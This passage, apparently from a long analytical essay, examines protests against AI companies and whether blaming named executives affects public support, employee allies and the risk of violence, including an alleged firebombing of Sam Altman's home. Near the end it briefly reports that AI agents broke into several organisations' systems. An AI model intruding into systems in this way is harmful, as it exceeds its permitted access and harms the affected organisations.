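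Young people's distrust of Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company, was also 75%. Protesters outside Google DeepMind have addressed Hassabis and rarely Pichai. The pollsters didn't ask about Hassabis. If young people distrust Pichai as much as Amodei, the hunger strike outside Anthropic probably isn't why they distrust Amodei.

Amodei wrote that month that the public's negative view of AI was "fundamentally a crisis of trust", with causes going back decades, and that ordinary people suspected companies, governments and the technology industry of trying to cheat them. Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026) reports that he saw few ways to win that trust, one of which was "actually curing cancer". His explanation is convenient for him, since three quarters of young people distrust him and it spreads the blame over the whole industry. But it fits fairly well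 with the similar scores for very different executives.

People's reasons for worrying about AI also differ from the protesters'. When the voters in the May poll described how AI could help or harm them, 34% cited job losses and 32% misinformation, and half named electricity, water or other environmental concerns about data centres. Many people in a crowd who hear a speaker accuse Amodei of gambling with human extinction will already distrust him, but mostly for other reasons.

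### Support for slowing AI down

Americans were turning against AI in general as the protests grew. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) cites Pew Research Center findings that more than half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had cooled, especially among young adults, after two years of improvement. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that 36% don't trust AI at all, up nine points in a year.

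Most American adults also think the government isn't doing enough to regulate AI. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 74% held this view in March 2026, up from 69% in April 2025. The protests probably didn't cause this rise, since it came before the largest American marches, and crowds of a few hundred could hardly have moved national opinion by five points.

People who support regulation don't necessarily support a pause. In the CNBC poll, 60% of young adults wanted data centre construction slowed, and half of Morning Consult's respondents wanted AI limited to selected tasks or avoided altogether. A person could give either answer because of an electricity bill or a bad experience with a chatbot, and have no view on whether OpenAI should train a larger model. A pollster asking about Trazzi's demand would also have to explain its condition.

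Public distrust of Congress also complicates Elmore's plan to work through it. In the May survey, 58% of voters favoured more federal regulation of AI, but 83% didn't trust Congress to regulate it responsibly. Among the young adults in the CNBC poll, 40% wanted the federal government to set the rules and 36% preferred an independent body of experts. Many people who distrust Altman also distrust Congress, which PauseAI US wants to oversee him, so anger at an executive could as easily make people cynical as lead them to write to a senator.

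### Separating the leader from the company

These polls can't show how naming an executive affects support, because respondents already had opinions formed over years of news. To find out, researchers would have to vary only the blame. They could give each person in a representative sample one of three short reports about a dangerous AI model, all describing the same danger, warnings and protesters' demands. In the first, a named chief executive decides to release the model despite the warnings. In the second, the company decides. In the third, the company releases it because its rivals are about to release theirs.

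After reading, participants would rate their anger and say what should happen to the executive. They would then say whether they supported a conditional pause, a treaty and mandatory outside audits, and how they felt about the protesters. Asking about both punishment and policy is essential, because *The Devil You Know* gives good reason to expect more anger but little guidance on how that anger affects support for a law. Offering participants the chance to send a message to a member of Congress would test whether they act on their answers.

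An experiment on naming executives should use a fictional executive for at least some participants. Sam Altman's rating is already so low that another accusation may not lower it much, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that naming people has no effect.

The sample would need to be large. If naming an executive shifts opinion by 0.14 standard deviations, as radical tactics did for moderate groups, the number of people needed for each version is roughly:

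*n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.14² = 800*

The 1.96 keeps the risk of mistaking chance for an effect at the usual level, and the 0.84 gives the researchers an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists. Three versions would require 2,400 people, less than a third of the number in the French experiment. To test whether blame has a different effect at a rally than at a blockade, researchers would need about four times as many people for each comparison.

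The study could also test the disagreement between the two camps. Halfway through, the researchers could tell some participants that the executive has resigned and that the company is continuing with the same plans. If support for a treaty then fell among readers of the first report but not among readers of the other two, Elmore would have good reason to keep executives' names out of her campaigns. If the first group's support held up, critics of personal campaigns would have to give up the claim that blaming Altman distracts people from the system that would replace him.

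## How employees, safety researchers and other campaigners reacted

A few thousand people matter more to these campaigns than most voters do, because they work on AI, study it, fund safety research or write laws. Alexander and Leicht feared that hostile campaigns would drive them away. Complaints about a hunger strike don't show that it lost campaigners any support, since people who dislike a protest may keep helping as before. To show damage, critics would need to find people who stopped helping. Similarly, an ally who starts doing more may have been moved by something other than the protests.

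| Possible ally | What they can do that protesters can't | How they might withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Company employees | Refuse work, reveal what happens inside, resign publicly | Refuse to sign statements or talk to campaigners |
| Outside safety researchers | Testify as experts and check companies' claims | Decline to appear with protesters |
| Effective altruists | Fund safety groups and supply trained staff | Cut grants |
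| Labour and environmental campaigners | Bring large memberships into a coalition | Keep to their own events |
| Sympathetic legislators | Pass laws and demand documents | Cancel meetings or drop bills |

### What effective altruists made of the fasts

Reichstadter's fast started an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a thread titled *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic*. One commenter thought it looked more like "delusional self-harm" than legitimate protest. The commenter reasoned that a hunger strike can attract attention or force its target to act, but that this one would never force Anthropic to do anything and would interest only people who already agreed. They concluded that it would only harm Reichstadter and anyone who copied him, and reported the post to the moderators so that fewer people would see it.

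National news outlets covered the fasts, so the prediction about attention was too pessimistic, but other people did copy Reichstadter. Another commenter was undecided about hunger strikes but thought effective altruists were "way too quick" to call them useless. This commenter had reviewed the evidence and was about 90% confident that large nonviolent protests work, but was unsure whether the finding applied to a fast. Seven readers marked their agreement and none disagreed, far too few to measure opinion in the movement.

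Both commenters argued about whether Reichstadter's fast was dangerous and whether it would work, and neither complained that he had singled out Amodei. A fast can make an executive who ignores it look like a villain, even when the striker is as polite as Trazzi was about Hassabis, so blame may have added to the discomfort. But many people in AI safety disliked protest long before anyone fasted. According to Transformer, Elmore said on a podcast in 2024 that people who truly understood the issue "tend to not like protesting". In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, she later accused effective altruists of a "serious courage problem" and said that their fear disappointed her, not their different ideas about how to bring about change.

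The unilateralist's curse, as they call it, gives them a better reason for caution than fear does. When many people consider the same risky action and any one of them can take it alone, the most optimistic person decides whether it happens. Suppose 50 people consider blockading an office, and each independently has a 4% chance of wrongly concluding that it would help. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.96<sup>50</sup>, or about 87%, even though almost everyone judged correctly. Someone who is nearly alone in favouring a blockade should therefore take the others' doubts seriously. But following this rule will also hold people back when the majority is wrong, as Stop AI's founders think it is.

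In December 2026, Pho described "a gap between AI safety advocates' urgency and their openness to drastic measures". The advocates may still be sincere. A person who expects a catastrophe within years should choose the tactic most likely to prevent it, and many advocates doubt that a blockade is that tactic. But they can't use this defence for long if their preferred methods aren't working either.

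### Employees at the door

Evidence of how employees reacted to the protesters outside their offices is mostly anecdotal. According to Dazed, Trazzi said that a close colleague of Hassabis had passed on Trazzi's letter. If so, at least one employee helped him in a way that no protester could have.

At a protest against military AI outside OpenAI in early 2026, people going in and out of the building were "studiously avoiding eye contact", according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*. The reporter assumed they were employees. They may have disliked the protest, been embarrassed by it, or just been in a hurry.

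InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report, relays Callender's claim that the Anthropic employees he met during his fast were sympathetic. The claim rests on his word alone, and the report is unreliable about what he said, since it turns his threat of bad press for Anthropic into a wish to spare the company bad press. Even if the employees did sympathise, they may have carried on with the same work.

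### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier* is better evidence because employees had to put their names to it. Its organisers published it on 28 July 2026, seventeen days after Trazzi led a crowd in swearing at Altman and Amodei. It had more than 1,100 signatures at launch and soon passed 1,200. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives.

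The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduces a count from that evening, which used LinkedIn to estimate each company's staff:

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatories | Estimated staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI showed more support for slowing AI down than staff at DeepMind, whose leader the July crowd had spared. This suggests that personal attacks on a chief executive don't turn his staff against the idea, but the comparison is weak because Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI, and its employees could see that Amodei had signed. Nobody knows how many would have signed in a year without protests. Given these figures, the chants are unlikely to have caused a mass withdrawal, but they could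 have put off a few dozen people.

Zvi also quotes statements from eight employees who signed. They write about competition, automated research and the lack of any means to slow down together, and none of them mentions protests. Some of their views are close to the campaigners'. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted decisions about the pace of progress "made through democratic processes rather than left to individual labs", which is Elmore's main argument. His colleague Micah Carroll wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development".

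Hunger strikers and other protesters may have persuaded some signatories, who would have had good reason not to say so in a public statement. The signatories' other reasons are easier to trace. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach a week before the letter appeared, and Altman said it was the first such incident he had felt "viscerally", Axios reported. The organisers probably needed more than a week to collect 1,100 names, so the breach may have increased support for a letter they were already preparing.

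The letter's wording also helped. One OpenAI employee called it the first letter of its kind that he found "meaningfully reasonable", because it asked the government for something the companies couldn't do alone, but said he wasn't in favour of stopping. The letter doesn't accuse any executive or mention extinction. Zvi thought it was right to leave the dangers vague, because people who disagreed about them could all sign.

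Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, thought the letter was still "softpedaling". The letter opens by saying that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this isn't guaranteed. Soares replied that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of destroying civilisation, nobody would introduce it by praising the commute. Campaigners who want employees to sign may have to accept wording that their own speakers find evasive.

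### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Six weeks after the letter, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He announced his decision on X, and 100 million people saw his posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). No march had reached that many people. People paid attention because he had helped build the systems he was warning about.

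Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it well but believed they had to be first because nobody else would be careful. In the passages quoted in Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives*, he blames companies and a race but names no executive. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) later made the charge more personal, describing him as criticising "AI leaders".

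He ended by asking other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway", or use the moment to demand different conditions. He said warning shots such as the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies more achievable, according to Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*. He did not credit the hunger strikers or the marchers in the passages these outlets published. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* places his departure in a series of resignations by safety-minded staff. Kokotajlo and Leike had left OpenAI in 2024, before Reichstadter's fast.

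Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on aligning AI systems with human intentions, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). A year after protesters began accusing Amodei of endangering everyone, one of his senior researchers could still publicly agree with a severe critic and keep his job. This is some evidence against the fear that hostility silences sympathetic employees. But Hubinger was answering a colleague, and he might have ignored the same words from a protester he didn't know.

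Two months later Coxon joined the protest outside his old employer on the day its shares began trading. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* quoted him as saying, "At this point, the companies are the problem". He wanted Anthropic to lobby governments and work with its rivals for a complete ban on recursive self-improvement. The July chants had evidently not put him off protesting. He is the clearest example of an insider who became more active, although he had not mentioned protest when he explained his reasons in September.

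David Krueger of Evitable, who spoke at the same protest, doubted that it would influence Anthropic's staff, some of whom he said had "really drunk the Kool-Aid". He may be right about some of them, but remarks like this are more likely to offend employees than an insult to Amodei is, because they are about the employees themselves. Even a researcher who thinks her chief executive is reckless can resent being called a dupe. The same is true of Elmore's description of Joe Carlsmith as a sellout.

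### Who marched together

The San Francisco march of March 2026 brought together people who had quarrelled. Soares and Elmore both spoke, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Reichstadter, whom Elmore had expelled from PauseAI for wanting to break the law, also took part, Futurism reported. So did members of QuitGPT, which wants people to give up ChatGPT, although PauseAI does not object to using existing models. They could all attend without settling these quarrels because the march was lawful and made one narrow demand.

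Soares's presence at the march is the strongest sign that outside experts had moved towards protest. He and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had long treated persuading the public as a distraction. A month before the march, they met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices. According to Transformer, they changed their approach because they realised they couldn't succeed through private influence alone, so the change shouldn't be credited to the fasts.

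On the Stop The AI Race event page, the organisers invited people to the summer march with the words "Bring your family, bring your dogs!" At the march, Trazzi led the crowd in chanting expletives. Financial Express reported that about 400 people attended, including AI workers. That was roughly twice as many as in March. Sloan published an admiring account the next day, praising the elegance of the demand. None of these reports cover people who stayed at home because they expected abuse, and anyone disgusted by the chants would more likely have skipped the next march than written about this one.

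The September march was much smaller, but it took place on a working day. By November, some people with reputations to lose were still willing to demonstrate, apparently undeterred by the chants. Kokotajlo, the AI educator Rob Miles and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, joined Coxon outside Anthropic. Zvi listed the protest under "Get Involved" in his newsletter that morning, beside a suggestion to work for Congress.

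The researchers kept some distance from lawbreaking. KTVU described two rallies: a morning event called Stop RSI, which the researchers attended, and a Stop AI protest that blocked the doors from noon. Other coverage blurred the distinction. KQED put the four arrests in its headline, though its report described more than 100 people who had mostly listened to speeches, and IBTimes UK wrote that the demonstrations had "escalated" later in the day. Leicht had warned that outsiders can't tell the factions apart, and holding the events at separate times did not prevent that confusion.

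### Campaigners with other grievances

On the same day in New York, a different coalition protested outside the Nasdaq exchange under the slogan "Stop Tech Oligarchs". The organisers included Stop Funding Billionaires, which worries that index funds will invest workers' pensions in overpriced AI shares. Common Dreams' *'Stop the Tech Oligarchs'* quotes an arrested protester who wanted a freeze on reckless AI development and no bailout when the bubble bursts.

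These campaigners are unlikely to object to blaming rich executives, since they do it themselves. Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing alliances for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that the underlying problem was "an unaccountable set of billionaire investors and executives". Union organisers may therefore be attracted by language that puts off Anthropic engineers. Shaunna Thomas of Guardrails Action, which supported the New York protest, however, focused on incentives, saying that calling a company a public benefit corporation doesn't remove the pressure to deliver profits.

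McCoy also argued in the spring that rich technology workers talking about extinction wouldn't "get hundreds of people to show up". The July march did draw hundreds, but many came to protest about rents, jobs and the environment, which partly supports his argument. Some safety researchers would rather not have such allies. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI, told Transformer that people with a poor understanding of the issue would overwhelm an alliance, and cited data centres' water use as something the two sides can't agree on.

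### Allies who broke away

The best-documented case of a group distancing itself from a campaigner involves the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit. It parted with John Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him as its director of public engagement. Clips had surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI down. According to Transformer, the centre said that such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman continued campaigning elsewhere.

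PauseAI's decision to disendorse PauseAI US may fit the alienation argument better. People who shared Elmore's aims disagreed on LessWrong about her public judgments of people, but that doesn't establish that those judgments caused the break. She had been criticising people in AI safety, including possible allies, as well as chief executives.

There is little sign that the protests put legislators off. In August 2025, British politicians signed PauseAI's letter about Google's missing safety report, two months after the group staged a mock trial outside DeepMind. The letter accused Google of breaking a specific promise, which is easier for a politician to support than a judgment of Hassabis's character.

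The most serious loss would be funding. When PauseAI appealed for donations on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, a commenter asked how it was telling volunteers that its funds would last only until October. The cause of the shortfall is unclear. Donors may have disliked the protests, preferred to fund research or had less to give. PauseAI could find out by asking donors who stopped giving.

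## Whether personal blame raises the risk of violence

Some critics fear that hostile campaigns will lead to violence as well as drive away allies. Twice in five months, San Francisco police dealt with alleged threats to kill people at OpenAI. One suspect, Sam Kirchner, had co-founded the protest group Stop AI. The other, Daniel Moreno-Gama, had posted on the public forum of another protest group, PauseAI, and prosecutors say he tried to murder Sam Altman.

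### The lockdown at OpenAI

On 21 November 2025, the day Kirchner missed his court hearing, OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. Goldman reported that callers had told the police Kirchner was threatening to go to several of the company's offices to "murder people". According to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, an internal OpenAI alert said an activist might have tried to get weapons.

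These are other people's accounts of what Kirchner said and did. Wilkins wrote in *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat* that it wasn't yet clear at the time whether Kirchner was the activist who had made the threats.

Stop AI said that earlier that week Kirchner had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to the group's money. It also said that he had renounced nonviolence, and that the victim feared Kirchner might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. Goldman names the victim as Matthew Hall, one of the group's leaders, and describes an internal dispute in which Kirchner reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. The quarrel may well have been about both money and tactics. Kirchner then disappeared.

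Little in Kirchner's recorded statements concerns Altman. When he blocked OpenAI's door in February 2025, he said that the company should not exist. According to an earlier Stop AI press release quoted in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, he said he would find "life not worth living" if AI replaced people in making scientific discoveries and doing jobs. He also feared extinction, but this statement expresses despair about a future in which people survive with nothing worthwhile to do.

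### The attack on Altman's home

Before dawn on 10 April 2026, someone threw an incendiary device at Altman's home. It set fire to the top of a gate, and nobody was hurt. Less than two hours later, police arrested Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. Security staff said he had struck the glass doors with a chair and told them he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

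In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Alexis Villalobos (2026) described a three-part document that police found on Moreno-Gama. One part, titled "Your Last Warning", contained a statement that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, a call for others to commit similar crimes, and a list of AI executives, board members and investors. Another discussed "our impending extinction". The last was a letter telling Altman that if he lived, he should take it as a sign to redeem himself. Moreno-Gama also appears to have emailed a version to people at his former college that day. Agents write such complaints to show probable cause for an arrest, and judges approve the warrant before a defence lawyer has tested the claims.

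He had limited contact with the protest groups. He joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. PauseAI said that none explicitly called for violence and that he had no other involvement. On 3 December 2025 he wrote that midnight was close and "it's time to actually act". A moderator warned him that PauseAI bans anyone who calls for violence, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). He also joined Stop AI's forum, where he introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. In a post on X cited by Goldman, Stop AI said that he received "a firm 'yes'" and then stopped posting.

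Between January and March he published six long essays online. In one, he compared building superior AI to the arrival of a conquering civilisation, and said it was happening "because a few insecure men at the top decided so". Later in the essay, he praised people willing to die and kill for their ideas.

News outlets reported a shooting near Altman's home two days after the fire. The shooter may have had no interest in AI, so without an established motive the shooting is not evidence about the effects of protesters' language.

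### The criminal case

State and federal prosecutors both charged Moreno-Gama. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) also lists attempted arson, attempted criminal threats and several offences involving destructive devices. He is accused of trying to murder Altman and a security guard, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), and the state charges carry sentences of 19 years to life.

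The federal charges are attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries a sentence of 5 to 20 years, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries a maximum of 10 years. Federal law counts an incendiary device as a firearm, so the second charge does not require a gun. The complaint describes no gun, although the District Attorney separately alleges that the defendant brought one from Texas.

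Reports also differ on whether the government considers the attack terrorism. The Associated Press quoted the United States Attorney, Craig Missakian, as saying that prosecutors "will treat this as an act of domestic terrorism". But in his full statement, he said they would do so if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026).

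The defence attributes the attack to mental illness. Diamond Ward, Moreno-Gama's public defender, told reporters that he had a history of autism and mental illness and was in "an acute mental health crisis". She called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). His parents said they had been trying to get him effective treatment. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins replied that the evidence showed an intent to kill, and that she would have brought the same case if the victim had been an average San Franciscan.

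He pleaded not guilty on 5 May. Ward said then that he had publicly advocated "peaceful measures" against the danger of AI, and the judge granted her request for a mental health evaluation, as SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026) reported. She told the court that he had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February. Prosecutors complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report, according to Courthouse News.

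At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which suspends prosecution while the defendant gets treatment. His lawyers weren't seeking it at that point. Ward said he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which prosecutors must show enough evidence to justify a trial. The outcome of that hearing is unclear.

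Even if Ward is right about the psychosis, the protesters' language may have mattered, because people with psychosis often build their delusions from ideas around them. A court must decide what Moreno-Gama intended and whether he was responsible for his actions, which is a different question from where he got his ideas.

### Altman's response

Hours after the attack, Altman published a blog post with a photograph of his husband and their small child. He wrote that he hoped the picture might dissuade the next attacker, "no matter what they think about me". He also accepted that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

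Altman didn't direct that request only at protesters. The Decoder understood it as an appeal to the industry, where companies had been quarrelling in public. Altman also suggested a link between the attack and The New Yorker's critical investigation of him, published days earlier, which he called "incendiary". He later withdrew that word on X, calling it a bad choice at the end of a tough day. He had also said that he underestimated "the power of words and narratives".

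He was right to withdraw it. Four months before the article appeared, Moreno-Gama had written that it was time to act, and his essays also predate it. The article could have affected when he acted, but it can't explain how he came to his views. It was also mainly about whether Altman tells the truth, while the document police found was about extinction. Treating careful reporting on a powerful man's honesty as incitement would make it unsafe for anyone to hold him to account.

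### The argument about radicalisation

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, blames the movement's predictions. She told Goldman that "apocalyptic AI rhetoric" can radicalise young, anxious people who want a purpose, even if nobody tells them to be violent. She pointed to a 2024 documentary, *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, in which Holly Elmore of PauseAI US urges activists to grasp how little time may be left. Weiss-Blatt acknowledged that Elmore never advocates violence, but said Elmore was "raising the stakes about doom". She saw the November lockdown as a warning that campaigners had ignored.

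The resemblance between Moreno-Gama's message about midnight and the film's title doesn't show that he had seen the film, because midnight is a common image for approaching catastrophe. His writings are better evidence for Weiss-Blatt's view. He expected extinction, believed that somebody had to act, and gave those beliefs as his reasons.

Her argument also applies to the executives, since Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have all publicly warned of extinction. An anxious 20-year-old could have learned from them to expect the end of the world, and might have found the warning more frightening because it came from people who build the technology. If everyone has to stop talking about extinction because a vulnerable person may hear, companies would have to stop warning the public too, which would be a serious loss if the danger is real.

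Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, objects to grouping PauseAI, which wants a law, with extremists who want to destroy technology by force. He told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign groups, and that ignoring their concerns could cause resentment and, at the margins, more extreme behaviour. He cited the Luddites, English textile workers who objected to how employers introduced machines and turned to violence after nobody listened.

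The Luddites were a large group of workers with a shared economic grievance, and an employer could have negotiated with them. Moreno-Gama apparently acted alone, and it's hard to say what concession would have satisfied him. Lubrano's advice is still sound for the many more people who are angry but peaceful. It would be better for companies to follow it before an attack, because if they make a concession just afterwards, the next attacker could conclude that violence works.

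Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders, thinks organised nonviolence matters more after the attack, "to give people something other than violence to do". PauseAI similarly argues that people without a peaceful outlet are more likely to act alone and without support.

The two cases provide little support for this argument. Moreno-Gama found two nonviolent groups but didn't take part in the campaigns of either. Kirchner had helped start his group, so he had all the peaceful activity and company that a movement could offer. But neither case disproves Sizemore's claim, because if a rally or a phone call to Congress has ever kept an angry person from violence, it wouldn't appear in police reports.

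### Fear of extinction and blame of a person

Weiss-Blatt criticises predictions of doom, not the practice of naming executives. A campaigner could predict extinction and blame only competition between companies, or call Altman dishonest without mentioning extinction. To learn which kind of message is more dangerous, researchers would need cases that contain one without the other, and these two are not such cases.

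| | Kirchner, November 2025 | Moreno-Gama, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged target | Staff at several OpenAI offices | Altman, people at OpenAI's headquarters, and others listed in a document |
| Tie to the groups | Co-founder of Stop AI | 34 messages on PauseAI's forum, brief contact with Stop AI's |
| Stated fear | Extinction, and a life without purpose | Extinction |
| Whom he blamed | OpenAI | "A few insecure men at the top", and Altman by name |
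| Other known pressures | A violent quarrel with colleagues | Psychiatric treatment since February; acute psychosis, according to his lawyer |

Kirchner mostly blamed a company, and the people he allegedly threatened were its ordinary employees. So a campaign that avoids Altman's name doesn't necessarily make anyone safer, and may only redirect anger toward people with less protection. In his writings, Moreno-Gama expressed both fear of extinction and blame of individuals. Nothing shows whether he would have gone to Altman's home if he had held only one of those beliefs.

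Personal blame could still plausibly raise the risk of violence. To decide on an attack, a person who fears extinction would also have to believe that lawful methods can't work in time, that harming a particular individual would help, and that killing is permissible. Almost everyone rejects the last belief, but presenting the threat of extinction as one man's doing supports the belief that harming him would help.

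Critics of personal campaigns recommend lobbying because, they argue, executives are replaceable. The same argument counts against violence. If OpenAI would continue without Altman, and its rivals would continue without OpenAI, an attack on him could not achieve the attacker's own aim of stopping the AI race.

### What research says about hostile language

Experiments suggest that aggressive political language most affects a minority of listeners. In *Fueling the Fire* (2014), the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe varied whether political messages contained mildly violent metaphors, such as "fighting" for a cause. The metaphors increased support for political violence mainly among people who already had aggressive personalities. This fits Weiss-Blatt's claim that the same words can influence a few followers while leaving most unmoved. But Kalmoe measured support for violence, not violent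 behavior, and very few people who say violence is sometimes justified ever commit any.

James Piazza studied real attacks in *Politician hate speech and domestic terrorism* (2020) and found that domestic terrorism was later more common in countries whose politicians used more hate speech. Other troubles in those countries may have caused both the speech and the terrorism. Hate speech by politicians also differs greatly from a protester's complaint about Amodei, since politicians reach millions of people and their hate speech usually attacks a whole ethnic or religious group.

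The legal scholar Susan Benesch uses the term "dangerous speech" for messages that make audiences more willing to accept violence. One of its hallmarks is a claim that another group threatens the audience's survival, which can make violence seem like self-defence. Benesch developed the idea mainly from violence between groups, but it suggests that extinction warnings and personal blame may be more dangerous together than apart. Telling listeners that Altman is about to kill their children gives them both a target, which "AI could kill everyone" lacks, and a reason to attack him, which "Altman misled his board" lacks.

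Such a statement can be dangerous even if the speaker sincerely believes it, or if part of it is true. The Stop AI member who called a trustee of Anthropic a murderer came close to making one. Trazzi also named an executive when he asked Hassabis to promise a conditional pause, but his request was nothing like such a statement, because he told listeners what Hassabis could peacefully do to satisfy them. Campaigners can stop using the language of killers and victims and still name the people they want to persuade.

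Research on attackers gives reason to doubt that any speech is the main cause of attacks. In *Assassination in the United States*, Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil (1999) examined 83 people who had attacked prominent Americans, or come close to it, since 1949. Many had been in despair or had other serious personal troubles, and their motives included fame, revenge and a wish to save the country or the world. Many had also considered more than one target. A campaign against a named executive might therefore affect such a person's choice of victim more than the decision to attack. It could put Altman in more danger even if it didn't change the number of attacks.

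### Why two cases can't give a rate

We can't calculate the rate of violence among people who heard campaigners blame Altman for the danger, because we don't know how many people heard it. With two suspects, the rate would be two in a million if a million people had heard the message, and 100 times lower if 100 million had. Kirchner also helped to write the message, so it isn't obvious that he should be counted among the people who heard it.

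Even if the rate of violence were known, a critic who blames campaigners for the incidents at OpenAI would need some idea of how many would have happened without them. Executives also face violence in industries where nobody predicts human extinction. In December 2024, for instance, a gunman killed Brian Thompson, who ran the health insurer UnitedHealthcare.

There have also been too few serious incidents to tell a harmless campaign from a harmful one. Suppose 1.5 incidents would be expected since 2023 without any personal blame, and that personal blame doubles this to 3. If incidents occur independently, the chance of seeing exactly two is about 25% in the first case and 22% in the second, so a count of two does little to show whether the campaigns had no effect or doubled the danger.

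Researchers could instead add questions about violence to an experiment that varies whether a report blames an executive, his company or competition. They would have to word the questions carefully, because Sean Westwood and colleagues showed in *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (2022) that vague questions and inattentive respondents had inflated earlier estimates of support. The experiment could show whether blame makes violence seem more acceptable, but not how many attacks would follow.

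### How the groups try to prevent it

PauseAI's rule against violence had some effect on its forum. A moderator noticed the message about midnight and warned its author. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as the group normally does after a ban, but stopped when they realised investigators might need them. Elmore stressed that the server was public and separate from the channels her American group uses to organise. She said Moreno-Gama had taken no further steps to join and never had an official role.

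Those precautions mainly protect the organisation. They keep a volunteer with violent ideas from speaking for PauseAI, and they let it say truthfully that he was never a member. They do less to protect the people he might attack. When Stop AI told Moreno-Gama that talk of violence would get him banned, he stopped posting, and the group lost track of someone who had just asked a worrying question.

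Moderators can't reliably pick out a future attacker. Fewer than a tenth of the people Fein and Vossekuil studied had communicated a direct threat to their target or the police, so a ban on explicit threats would miss most such people. A broader filter would catch too many harmless people, since almost any campaigner might write "it's time to actually act". Suppose one of a forum's 10,000 members is dangerous, and moderators flag 90% of dangerous members and 1% of harmless ones. They would flag about 100 harmless people, and each flagged person would have less than a 1% chance of being dangerous.

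Given those odds, a private conversation is a better first response to an ambiguous message than a ban. The moderator can find out what the person meant, connect someone in distress with help, and call the police if the answer is alarming. Stop AI had much more evidence about Kirchner, who had allegedly hit a colleague and renounced nonviolence in front of people who knew him. The group publicly identified him the day after the lockdown, although he was its co-founder and the news was bound to embarrass it.

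## Whether the pressure reached company policy and law

Campaigners who blame executives risk losing allies and encouraging a violent stranger, but they accept those risks because they want companies and governments to slow AI down. In 2026, companies and governments did some of what the campaigners had asked. OpenAI suspended training for about two weeks, Anthropic postponed its next model, and six companies agreed at the White House to let outsiders check their safety controls. Protests came before all of these decisions, but by then AI agents had also broken into several organisations' systems, and the executives had other reasons to act.

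### What protest has done to other companies

One of the best-known studies of protest and business looks at investors. King and Soule (2007), in *Social Movements as Extra-institutional Entrepreneurs*, took protests against American corporations that The New York Times reported between 1962 and 1990, and examined what happened to each company's share price. They measured the abnormal return, which is the difference between how a share moved and how it would normally have moved given the rest of the market that day:

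*abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)*

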